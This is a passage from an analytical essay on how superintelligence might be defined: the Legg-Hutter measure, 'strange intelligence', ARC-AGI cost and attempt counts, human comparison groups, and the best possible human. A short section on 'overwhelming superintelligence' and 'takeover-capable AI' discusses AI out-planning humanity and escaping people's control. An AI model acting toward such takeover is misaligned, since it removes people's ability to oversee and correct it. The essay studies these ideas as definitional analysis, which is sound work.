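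No agent does better than AIXI on average, but many do better at particular tasks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. Genewein and colleagues point out that this compares a learning method with a finished product. A fair test would first give AIXI all the data that a self-driving car's software learned from.

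Nobody can run that test, because AIXI is not computable. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require running shorter programs to see what they do, but some run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of those in advance. Even if the complexities were known, working through every possible future would take an impractical amount of computing. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no algorithm can even produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on AIXI's choices. Such an algorithm does exist for an agent that may fall short of the best by a small fixed amount.

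Computable agents can therefore get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score but never reach it. If rewards count for less the later they arrive, a long enough table of AIXI's early actions would do almost as well as AIXI, though nobody knows how to fill it in. So there is no natural threshold for superintelligence near the top of the scale.

Leike and Hutter found a reference machine under which no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999. It gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which one first move earns the maximum reward forever and the other earns nothing. A threshold placed in that range would separate agents only by their first move.

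Genewein and colleagues use the scale to explain what "more intelligent" means and say they don't need exact scores for AGI and ASI. That is reasonable in a paper about how AI might get from AGI to ASI, but a law or safety policy needs a threshold. The obvious starting point is the human score, which nobody knows. Legg and Hutter suggested that it might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses. If so, a program could score higher than people without being better at anything they care about.

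An examiner could generate random programs, use them as test environments and average the results, but Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Genewein and colleagues mention limiting the tasks to those of current or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees and bring back the choice of which tasks count, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid.

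### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are many kinds of goal and environment, and no correct way to sort and weight them. So for any formula that gives a system a precise overall score, there is an equally plausible one that gives a very different score. If abilities rose and fell together, the choice of formula would hardly matter, because all the plausible formulas would give roughly the same result. Some human abilities may rise and fall together, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see little reason to expect the same across species or in machines.

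Some researchers call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and AI's patterns "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence can be far better than people in one area and worse in another. Even within the same area, it can combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make.

One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture too slightly for people to notice, yet a program that recognised the original now gets it badly wrong. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments which found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

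Some researchers conclude that failure at an easy task does not, on its own, show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Success at a single task is not enough to show that a system has it, either. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but a test that predicts other abilities in people may not predict them in a machine.

This is a good reason not to announce or rule out superintelligence on the basis of one task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and propose dropping the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. That doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale. If Agent A had beaten Agent B at all three tasks in the example above, it would have had the higher score under any weights. Likewise, a system that beat people at every task would be ahead of them on every plausible scale, and nobody would have to choose one. The difficulty returns when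 a definition uses "virtually all", because someone then has to decide whether the exceptions matter.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that such a system will appear. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as human brains and AI systems are built differently. Different designs make different patterns of ability likely, but even a system's weakest ability could be above the human level. The argument therefore needs a further reason to think AI's weak points will stay below that level.

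Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, agree that intelligence is not a single number. But in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that humans far outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single number either. They add that humans reached the Moon despite having plenty of limitations, and that AI could likewise have limitations and still far surpass humans.

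The chimpanzee comparison shows that one kind of mind can have a decisive lead over another without any agreed scale, but it doesn't show that the lead has to cover virtually every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list things that humans can't do, such as sensing electric fields in water or communicating with dolphins by echolocation. Lacking these abilities hasn't stopped humans from dominating the animals that have them. The comparison therefore supports a threshold based on the abilities that decide who controls what happens, such as planning, invention and cooperation. A system could cross that threshold while still failing at some easy tasks. The human lead over chimpanzees is so large that nobody has to weigh one ability against another to see it, but judging a system near the threshold would require that weighing.

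### Tasks with no room to improve

At some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, humans can already perform as well as possible. Chance can also set a limit. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time, and greater intelligence can't improve on that. Legg and Hutter describe an extreme case, a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It is hard to predict what will happen there, but even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

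Read literally, Good's definition makes superintelligence impossible, because "all" activities include noughts and crosses, which always ends in a draw if both sides play well. He can't have meant this, and later wordings avoid the problem. "Virtually all" and "practically every" allow exceptions. "Domains" helps because noughts and crosses is only a small part of the domain of games, and most of that domain has plenty of room for improvement on human play. "Of interest" helps because few adults care about noughts and crosses.

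"Virtually all" is imprecise because it allows exceptions both for tasks where no system could beat people and for a few tasks where the system is worse than people. A more exact rule would require the system to beat people wherever that is possible and at least match them everywhere else. The definition of "superhuman AGI" in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* includes only the second half of this rule, because it requires a lead in just one game.

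The Legg-Hutter score needs no special rule for such tasks. Suppose the three-task example gains a fourth task, with a weight of 1/8, at which both agents are perfect. On the first machine, both scores rise by 0.125, so Agent A's lead is still 0.077, but the ratio between the scores falls from 1.39 to 1.24. A definition that required a superintelligence to score some multiple of the human score would therefore become harder to meet with each such task added.

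To apply the more exact rule, an examiner has to know how much room there is to do better than people. Mathematicians can prove that a player of noughts and crosses or draughts is "optimal", the top level of the alignment writers' ladder, but nobody can prove this about a doctor or a teacher. Without a proof, a developer could explain away any tie by saying that people had already reached the limit. A safer approach would be to exempt a task only when someone can show where the limit is, and to count every other tie against the system.

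Even when a machine can't beat people on one measure of a task, it can beat them on another, such as speed. A computer could play a million perfect games of noughts and crosses while a child plays one, so it is superhuman if the task is to play as many perfect games as possible in an hour.

### Cost and number of attempts

Even for a single task that leaves plenty of room to outperform people, "superhuman" can be ambiguous, because a system that produces better results may also cost more or need more attempts. One system might beat everyone alive but cost $10,000 each time, while another beats only the average person but costs a few cents. Both are superhuman in some sense, but they would have very different effects on the world.

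The best-known example comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests begun by the researcher François Chollet and meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the original version, the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It made six attempts at each puzzle, which cost $2,680 in total, or about $27 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024).

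If cost rose in proportion to computing, o3's higher score cost about $4,600 per puzzle. A person could solve one for about $5, and paid online workers averaged about 64% on a public set of similar puzzles. At its higher setting, o3 therefore scored better than a typical paid worker but, on that estimate, cost roughly 900 times as much, so whether it was superhuman depended on whether cost counted.

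The number of attempts matters separately from the cost. A system with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a better than 99.99% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. This is useful only if something can identify the right answer. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so failed attempts do no harm, but a surgeon or a negotiator usually gets only one attempt. A system that needs many attempts could therefore be superhuman at proving theorems and dangerous in an operating theatre, even with the same success rate per attempt in both. To compare it fairly with people, an examiner has to give both the same number of attempts or explain why not.

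Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the puzzle tests, treats efficiency as part of intelligence, and its *Leaderboard* plots each score against cost per task. The two positions partly agree, because the Legg-Hutter score does reward agents that learn quickly from little experience. A definition of superintelligence can more simply treat cost as one of its conditions. It can then limit how much a system may spend without settling whether an expensive answer is a less intelligent one.

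High scores on the ARC puzzles no longer require enormous spending. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that none of the o3 models it covers scored above 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition, where entrants had to work offline with limited hardware. The winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard after running for twelve hours on four modest graphics chips.

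The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no instructions, and models' scores depend heavily on the software that connects them to the game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). With software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the second kind of software.

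A higher score had cost more with o3, but not with GPT-6 Astra. With the first kind of software, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because it finished the games in fewer moves. People can solve all of these games, so a system can't beat them on completion alone, but it can beat them by using fewer moves. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person tested.

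Test conditions can make a system's abilities look more uneven than they are. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet it did badly at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, which made it look like a clear case of strange intelligence. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model's score tripled once the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Much of its apparent weakness came from having to play without a record of its own reasoning.

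## One person, a large team or all of humanity

The threshold for superintelligence usually rises with the number of people a system has to outperform. A system can outperform every individual and still achieve less than a research field, or outperform a research field and still achieve less than humanity as a whole. Definitions have used all three as the comparison group, and a recent one from OpenAI also lets the humans use AI.

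### Which individual?

"The best human" can mean the one person who does best across the whole set of tasks, or the best person at each task, such as a chess champion for chess and a leading surgeon for surgery. The second standard is much harder to beat because no one person has all those skills.

Richard Ngo relied on this distinction in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), where he forecast that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing practical plans. For example, it would write better business plans than any one person could, averaged over all the companies that the consulting firm McKinsey has advised. The forecast did not require AI to beat the best planner in each industry.

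A system that merely matched the experts in every field would still outclass any individual. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but place it between AGI and ASI as they define them.

### Tens of thousands of experts

One ASI might consist of millions of copies of a program working in parallel, which makes it unclear whether to compare it with one person or many. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring an ASI to outperform large groups of experts at virtually all tasks. At a minimum, it must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural products (such as textbooks) available in 2010. A group that size is about as large as a specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI must also finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth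 of the time or less.

Groups don't do better than individuals at everything. Committees rarely write good novels, for example. Genewein and colleagues address this in a footnote by counting the best result the group could achieve by any means, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. Adding people therefore never lowers the threshold, since a group playing chess can let its strongest player choose every move.

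The 2010 date keeps the comparison group's ability fixed. Without it, the threshold would rise as better tools and education made people more capable. The date is also assumed to prevent the experts from inventing an ASI to do the work, which is supported by the fact that AI researchers had not built one by 2020.

By then, however, the field had built AlphaGo Zero. Read literally, the definition requires an ASI to play Go better than any program that tens of thousands of experts could write in ten years, which is a much higher bar than beating the best human player. The same is true of any other task that people could have automated in that time.

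The real 2010s also give a rough idea of what such groups can do. Around 2000, theorists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Nobody refuted it in the 2010s. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof that a computer checked step by step, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. This somewhat overstates the AI's advantage over the research field on this one task, because most theorists believed the hypothesis and few were trying to refute it.

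### When adding people no longer helps

Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative, the "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This resembles the "efficient" level on the alignment writers' ladder, but applies to general intelligence instead of a single domain.

The alternative definition sets a higher bar than the first. Suppose that on an overall scale the experts score 70, the system scores 80, and the two together score 90. The system outperforms the experts, but it isn't an ASI under this definition because people still add ten points. In chess, this stage lasted about two decades, until mixed teams of people and programs began losing to programs alone. Genewein and colleagues think the gap between the two definitions could be large if people can use AI to extend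 their abilities far into the range of superintelligence.

The alternative has the advantage of not needing a technology date. The people always work with the system itself, so inventing a better tool helps them only if it improves on the system. A system weaker than the people can't pass, because they could ignore it and the combined score would then be their own.

Genewein and colleagues nevertheless keep their first definition. The alternative sets a higher bar, and it also encourages people to overlook that humans would be far from obsolete even if they could add no useful thinking to a powerful ASI. It would still take humans to use the ASI to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

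This is partly an objection to the name, since a test could measure whether people improve the results without implying that they serve no other purpose. But the test would also be hard to apply. An architect, human or machine, designs a better house after asking the clients how they want to live. If those answers count as help, no system could pass on this task. An examiner would have to separate information about what people want from help with the thinking, and the two often come in the same conversation.

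### Eight billion people for a year

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo starts by defining a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts at most mental tasks when the experts have time *t* for each one. A one-second AGI must beat them at tasks like recognising objects and answering trivia questions, a one-hour AGI at exams and most office tasks, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or making scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI beats experts at "basically everything", because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts. In 2023, Ngo thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

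He expected that the first system to reach 100 hours on this scale would be far better than any human at one-hour tasks. To describe that kind of superiority, he added the size of the human group, *n*. This gives the (t,n)-AGI, and he set the bar for superintelligence at eight billion people working for a year. He set aside how much computing the AI uses, because he expected that a system able to do a task at all would almost always need only a tiny share of the world's computers.

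Person-years, the number of people multiplied by the years they work, give a rough comparison of the two thresholds. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the experts in the DeepMind definition work for a total of 30,000 × 10 = 300,000 person-years. The total for Ngo's group is eight billion, about 27,000 times as many. The 300,000 figure is uncertain because Genewein and colleagues elsewhere refer only to "thousands" of experts working for years. If 3,000 people worked for five years, the total would be 15,000 person-years, a twentieth as many.

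More person-years don't always make a group harder to beat, because some steps must wait for the results of earlier ones. If a project needs *s* years of these serial steps and *w* person-years of work that people can divide freely, a group of *n* people needs *s* + *w*/*n* years.

| Project | Serial steps (*s*) | Shared work (*w*) | 30,000 people, ten-year limit | Eight billion people, one-year limit |
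|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 100,000 person-years | 6.3 years: finish | 3 years: run out of time |
| B | 6 months | 1,000,000 person-years | 33.8 years: run out of time | 6 months: finish |

A system could therefore beat all of humanity at Project A and still lose to the 30,000 experts, who have more time. Ngo would answer that few projects are like A. He mentions the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as work that took people much longer than a year, but says that such projects almost always split into parts that don't require an understanding of the whole. That is plausible for a large software project, but less clear for a proof whose later steps nobody can formulate until someone has finished the earlier ones.

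Measuring ability in person-years also leaves out the time people spent training. A reader commenting on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* points out that the physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions built over many years. Another reader objects that learning a profession, such as surgery, takes longer than a year. Comparing an AI with people who are already surgeons doesn't test whether it could learn a profession that doesn't exist yet.

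The most obvious objection to Ngo's bar is that eight billion people could never work together on one task. A reader raised this under the essay and asked how anyone would measure the result. About a quarter of those people are children, and many of the adults would have to keep growing food. Communication would also be a problem, because a group of 30,000 contains about 450 million pairs of people, while eight billion people form about 32 billion billion. Managers and departments mean that most pairs never have to talk, but they take time and lose information. Genewein and colleagues warn that even groups of AIs may soon see diminishing returns as they grow, because they need extra organisation.

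The height of Ngo's bar therefore depends on how well the eight billion people cooperate. If they cooperate as badly as real people would, they might achieve less in a year than a well-run company achieves in ten. Perfect cooperation would make the bar extremely high, but nobody has ever seen such a group, so nobody knows what it could do. The DeepMind definition also assumes good coordination, but a strong reason to prefer it is that organisations of tens of thousands of people exist and examiners can look at their record.

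An AI could reach either threshold partly by running as many copies. Suppose it equals the experts in every field and works ten times as fast. In one year, 30,000 copies would do 300,000 person-years of work, and they could complete a sequence of steps that would take experts ten years. If the copies cooperated as well as experts do, they would match a group of 30,000 experts in a tenth of the time, although no copy would be better than an expert at anything except speed. They might cooperate better, because copies can share what they learn directly. Bostrom's concept of collective superintelligence allows for this route.

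Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the past decade's trends continued for another ten years, effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) would grow ten-billion-fold. Where one copy of an AI can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive. They stress that the trends may not last. Even if they don't, a threshold based on what large groups can do partly measures how much hardware a system's owner has, and the system could cross it without any change to its program.

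### The dispute over "overwhelming superintelligence"

Some AI safety researchers want a separate term, "overwhelming superintelligence", for AI that is far more intelligent than humanity as a whole, because people now use "superintelligence" for much weaker systems, including ones that are brilliant at some coding tasks but can't stay focused. Insisting on the older meaning would make it harder to talk to others who study AI, so they prefer an awkward new term that nobody else will want to use for something else. They call AI that is only somewhat more capable than any person "moderate" superintelligence, and think people might build it without disaster. An overwhelming superintelligence could out-plan all of humanity, so even a slight mismatch between its goals and human ones could have extreme results.

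Others see no reason to replace the word "superintelligence". Bostrom's definition already requires a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains, and until recently hardly anyone used the word for a system that beats most people at a few tasks. The word also suggests a different category of ability, just as Superman is not just slightly stronger than the strongest man. However, "super" can also mean "better", and some people who like the Superman comparison still want a new term because they expect marketing to weaken the meaning of the old one.

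The new term does describe a higher threshold. Defenders of the old word are right about the margin, but they overlook the comparison group. Bostrom's definitions compare a system with "the best human brains" or with "humans", and neither phrase clearly means humanity working together. A system could far outperform every individual and still achieve less than a well-organised research field.

Another objection is that "overwhelming" describes a situation more than a level of intelligence, because whether an AI could overwhelm people also depends on their defences. Humanity would probably use only part of its strength, in which case the AI would only have to outwit the people who managed to coordinate against it. The coordination problem that makes Ngo's bar hard to define would in practice make humanity easier to beat. Individual people have conquered large parts of the world while being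 cleverer than those around them in only limited ways.

For this reason, some prefer the term "takeover-capable AI", which refers directly to the danger and doesn't require any particular level of intelligence. Another suggestion is to distinguish AI that people can't control from AI that could build something people can't control, because the two call for different precautions. The number of AI copies also matters. If many copies coordinate closely, the most cautious comparison is between all of them together and as many people as could effectively cooperate.

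### People with AI assistants

OpenAI has compared advanced AI with both individuals and organisations. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The top level of the company's five-level internal scale from 2024 was AI that can do the work of an organisation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward human level problem solving* (2024).

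By November 2025, OpenAI was describing progress by how long a task would take a person. This works for tasks that take hours or weeks, but The Decoder's *OpenAI suggests your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* quotes the company's admission that it has no clear way to reason about AI that can do tasks that would take one person centuries. An individual is no longer a useful basis for comparison when a task takes longer than a career. The 300,000 person-years in the DeepMind definition would take one person 3,000 centuries.

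In April 2026, OpenAI compared AI with individuals who have AI assistance. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy proposals for a world with superintelligence, defines superintelligence as AI capable of "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", as quoted in Patheos' *OpenAI’s Proposed “Industrial Policy”*. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, omits the condition about assistance and describes superintelligence only as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans. Without that condition, the threshold is much lower, because a system that beats an unaided mathematician may do no better than a mathematician using last year's model.

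"Assisted by AI" could refer to three kinds of assistant. One is the system under test. If the humans can use that system, they can always submit its answers as their own, so it can at best tie with them unless they wrongly overrule it. The definition then comes close to requiring that humans be obsolete.

If the humans are allowed to use an older AI, the definition needs a cutoff date. The strict version of TED-AI, for example, allows experts only the tools of January 2023.

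If the humans in the comparison can use the best AI available from anyone else, the threshold depends on how capable competing systems are. Suppose two companies release equally good systems, both far beyond any unaided person. Experts using one system would match the other, so neither would be a superintelligence. If one company then shut its system down, the other company's system might become a superintelligence without changing.

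The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that OpenAI considers the transition to superintelligence already under way, because its systems have progressed from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and may soon handle projects that take months. That trend shows that AI is improving, but not how far it is ahead of the people who use it, since they are improving too.

### Choosing a date for the tools

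Allowing people to use tools can raise the human baseline considerably. Magnus Carlsen's chess rating is about 2,840, but he could play at about 3,650 by copying Stockfish's moves. That 810-point gain is larger than the 680-point lead that the AI Futures Project's definition would require over Carlsen on his own.

Every human baseline includes the tools of some period, even if the definition doesn't specify which. A person without writing or schooling could hardly attempt most of the tasks these definitions cover, so removing every tool wouldn't give a useful baseline.

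A fixed date lets people compare systems built years apart, but it becomes less informative over time. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes translating Bun, a 500,000-line program, from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. Zig did not exist in 2010, and Rust had no stable version until 2015. Experts limited to 2010 technology would have to recreate both languages first, so beating them at this task is little evidence of how AI compares with today's programmers.

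A baseline that moves with technology suits questions about safety better, because people trying to control an AI would use the best tools they had. That baseline could still fall behind AI. Genewein and colleagues expect faster computers to help AI much more than they help people, since an AI can use them to think faster, hold more in memory and run more copies of itself. Some critics argue that what people call superintelligence is the same kind of thinking with better resources and higher speed, but even if they are right, people can't equip their own brains in the same way.

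A moving baseline can also make a limit on AI meaningless. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. How much the limits restrict AI depends heavily on whether "human abilities" include what people can do with AI.

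Suppose an unaided person has an ability of 1, an AI has an ability of *a*, and the rule allows the AI to be at most twice as capable as people. If the rule compares the AI with unaided people, the limit is 2. Now suppose it compares the AI with people who work with it. If the AI adds a quarter of its ability to a person's own, an assisted person has an ability of 1 + *a*/4, and the limit becomes 2 + *a*/2, which the AI reaches at *a* = 4. If the AI adds half of its ability, the limit becomes 2 + *a*, which the AI can never reach.

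In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That would be fair in the last case, but the proposal also requires a company to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This is a more practical test than a ratio, because better tools loosen the limit only if they help people monitor the models.

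## The best possible human as the yardstick

A definition can also compare AI with the best human who could possibly exist. Under one such definition, superhuman general AI outperforms every actual human, while superintelligence exceeds anything a human could theoretically do. A system that beat everyone alive at every mental task would still not be superintelligent if some possible person could match it.

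### Who has proposed it

No standard text sets out this criterion. The closest statement comes from Shane Legg, co-creator of the Legg-Hutter score and co-founder of DeepMind. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), he describes a scale that starts with "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that people typically can. "Full AGI" covers "the full spectrum of what's possible with human cognition", including new theories in physics and great symphonies, and superintelligence begins somewhere beyond that. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

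Legg offered this definition tentatively, saying that every definition of superintelligence he had tried had significant problems. Within a few sentences he also raised the threshold from "beyond" what is possible for humans to "far beyond" it.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, drew the line in nearly the same place in early 2026. He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that an AGI must have all the cognitive abilities humans have, including the kind that led Einstein to general relativity. When Kantrowitz suggested that others would call such a system a superintelligence, Hassabis disagreed, arguing that the human brain is capable of these things because individual people have done them. He reserved "superintelligence" for abilities beyond human intelligence, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or plugging weather satellites into one's brain.

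These examples don't set a clear threshold. Mathematicians already work in 14 dimensions using algebra, although they can't picture them, and a brain connected to a satellite would have more data but not necessarily more intelligence. Hassabis added "not yet, anyway", so he may think people could gain these abilities.

Some other definitions could also be read as referring to the best possible human. Good's "any man however clever" could include men cleverer than any who has lived. *Superintelligence FAQ*, from 2016, describes a mind "much more intelligent than any human", where "any" could mean any possible human. Bostrom's "best current human minds" rules out this reading, as does the comparison group used by Genewein and colleagues, a large team of real experts.

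Legg and Hassabis both describe what humans could do by listing the feats of different people, which leaves open whether one person would have to be capable of all of them. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that people can't easily transfer their abilities to one another, while an AI could in theory combine them all.

The criterion can apply to each task separately or to a whole mind. A system that combined Einstein's physics with Mozart's music might exceed what any one person could do, but it would not meet the task-by-task version, because humans have reached both levels. Hassabis's answer implies this stricter version.

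### The appeal of a bar that stays still

Thresholds based on actual people move when the people change. If Magnus Carlsen gave up chess, the best active player would be weaker, and a program could become superhuman without improving. A new prodigy or a better training method would raise the threshold, and a larger population usually would too.

The best possible human doesn't depend on who happens to be born or how schools teach. Under this yardstick, whether a system counts as superintelligent wouldn't change because a human champion had retired or improved.

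The criterion also removes the need to choose a margin by which a superintelligence must surpass the best actual human. It must surpass that person by more than the best possible human would.

To test for minimal AGI, Legg would compare a system with typical human performance on a large set of tasks, which examiners can measure. They can't measure a system's distance from the best possible human in the same way, because no such person has ever existed.

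### Four kinds of possible human

"Possible human" has at least four meanings, and they put the threshold in very different places.

| Possible human | What the definition allows | What would move the bar |
|---|---|---|
| The best who has lived | Anything that someone has already done | A new record |
| A human with ideal training | The best teaching, practice and health for people as they are now | Nothing, if "ideal" includes methods nobody has invented |
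| The best that existing genes and upbringing could produce | Any combination of the gene variants people carry, in any environment that exists | New mutations or new kinds of upbringing |
| A biologically enhanced human | New genes, drugs, larger brains or implants | New technology, unless the definition already includes it |

A threshold based on the best human who has ever lived does not fall when a champion dies, but a new genius can still raise it, because the best ability so far is not necessarily the human limit. This definition also barely differs from that of superhuman general AI, because it only adds the dead to the comparison group.

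Biological enhancement has the opposite problem, because unless the definition limits how much is allowed, hardly any AI could exceed the best possible human. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith lists constraints on the human brain, including cell count, energy supply, communication speed and memory capacity. Enhancement might loosen any of these. A room-sized brain with artificial nerves would be free of most of them, but few people would call someone with such a brain human.

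Carlsmith argues that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. *Why do people think humans are stupid* gives an evolutionary reason to agree. People built civilisations almost as soon, by evolutionary standards, as the smartest of them could, so humans may be about as unintelligent as a species can be and still develop a civilisation. AI Impacts, in *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), also knows of no reason to think human brains are near the limits of possible intelligence.

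These arguments about minds in general support the view that a machine could exceed every human, but they don't show how far the best possible human is above the best actual one. Humans could be far below the limit for minds of any kind and still be close to the limit for brains like theirs.

### What the best of billions reveals

Suppose mental ability is a single, normally distributed quantity. A simple estimate of the highest ability in a group is the level that, on average, one member exceeds. That level is about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean for the 8 billion people alive today, and about 6.7 for the roughly 117 billion who have ever lived.

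| Group | People | Record, in standard deviations above the mean | On an IQ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large city | 1 million | 4.8 | 171 |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | 6.3 | 195 |
| Everyone who has ever lived | 117 billion | 6.7 | 201 |
| A thousand Earths | 8 trillion | 7.3 | 210 |

Including everyone who has ever lived makes the group almost 15 times as large as the population alive today, but raises the highest score by only 0.4 standard deviations, or six IQ points. Raising it by one full standard deviation would take about a thousand times today's population.

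The record rises slowly because people become rarer further from the mean. But a normal distribution never reaches zero, so it has no maximum. A similar distribution cut off at eight standard deviations would give almost exactly the same records for all four groups. Even a perfect list of history's greatest minds therefore couldn't show whether the human limit is just above the record or far beyond it.

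The figure for everyone who has ever lived probably also overstates what people have achieved. Many of the 117 billion died as children, and most of the rest never learned to read, so the person with the most talent for mathematics may never have studied it.

The IQ figures in the table only translate the standard deviations into more familiar numbers. A modern IQ score is a rank. Test makers give the test to a sample, set the average at 100 and count each standard deviation as 15 points. With a sample of 2,000 people, the highest score they can establish directly is about 149, which one person in 2,000 exceeds. To establish a score of 195, they would have to test everyone alive, and they would then know who came first but not by how much.

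At still higher scores, even a rank stops being meaningful. An IQ of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in 10^784 would reach, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Some famous IQs above 200 come from an older method, which divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performed like a typical 12-year-old scored 200. The method doesn't work for adults, because a typical 60-year-old is not twice as capable as a typical 30-year-old.

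*Superintelligence FAQ* uses two invented scales to illustrate how AI might progress. On the first, a chimpanzee scores 30, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On the second, their scores are 60, 98 and 100. The order is the same on both scales, but it doesn't determine how far apart the three are. Einstein is further above the average person than that person is above the chimpanzee on the first scale, but barely ahead of the average person on the second.

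### Estimates from genetics

Researchers can use genetics to estimate human potential without waiting for someone to set a new record. In Nautilus in 2014, the physicist Stephen Hsu wrote that a person engineered to have the favourable version of every gene variant that affects intelligence might be about 100 standard deviations above average, which he put at more than 1,000 IQ points. He doubted that IQ scores mean anything in this range, but was confident that such a person would far surpass everyone who has ever lived.

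Hsu imagined that this person might have nearly perfect recall, think very fast and be able to visualise shapes in higher dimensions. If so, thinking in 14 dimensions, Hassabis's example, may be humanly possible after all.

A simplified model shows where a figure like 100 comes from. It treats 10,000 gene variants as coin tosses, with heads as the favourable version. An average person gets 5,000 heads, and the standard deviation is 50. Someone with the maximum of 10,000 heads is 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations. The luckiest of the 117 billion people who have ever lived would have only about 5,335 heads.

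Hsu's *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) attributes between 50% and 80% of the variation in intelligence to genes, based on studies of twins and adopted children. That range applies to the kinds of families that agencies usually allow to adopt, and severe deprivation may reduce the genetic share. If the share is 50%, the person with 10,000 heads would still be about 71 standard deviations, or more than 1,000 IQ points, above average in measured intelligence.

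The result depends more on the number of variants and how common the favourable versions are. With 1,000 variants instead of 10,000, the genetic maximum falls from 100 standard deviations to 32. With 10,000 variants, it falls to 33 if the average person already has 90% of the favourable versions.

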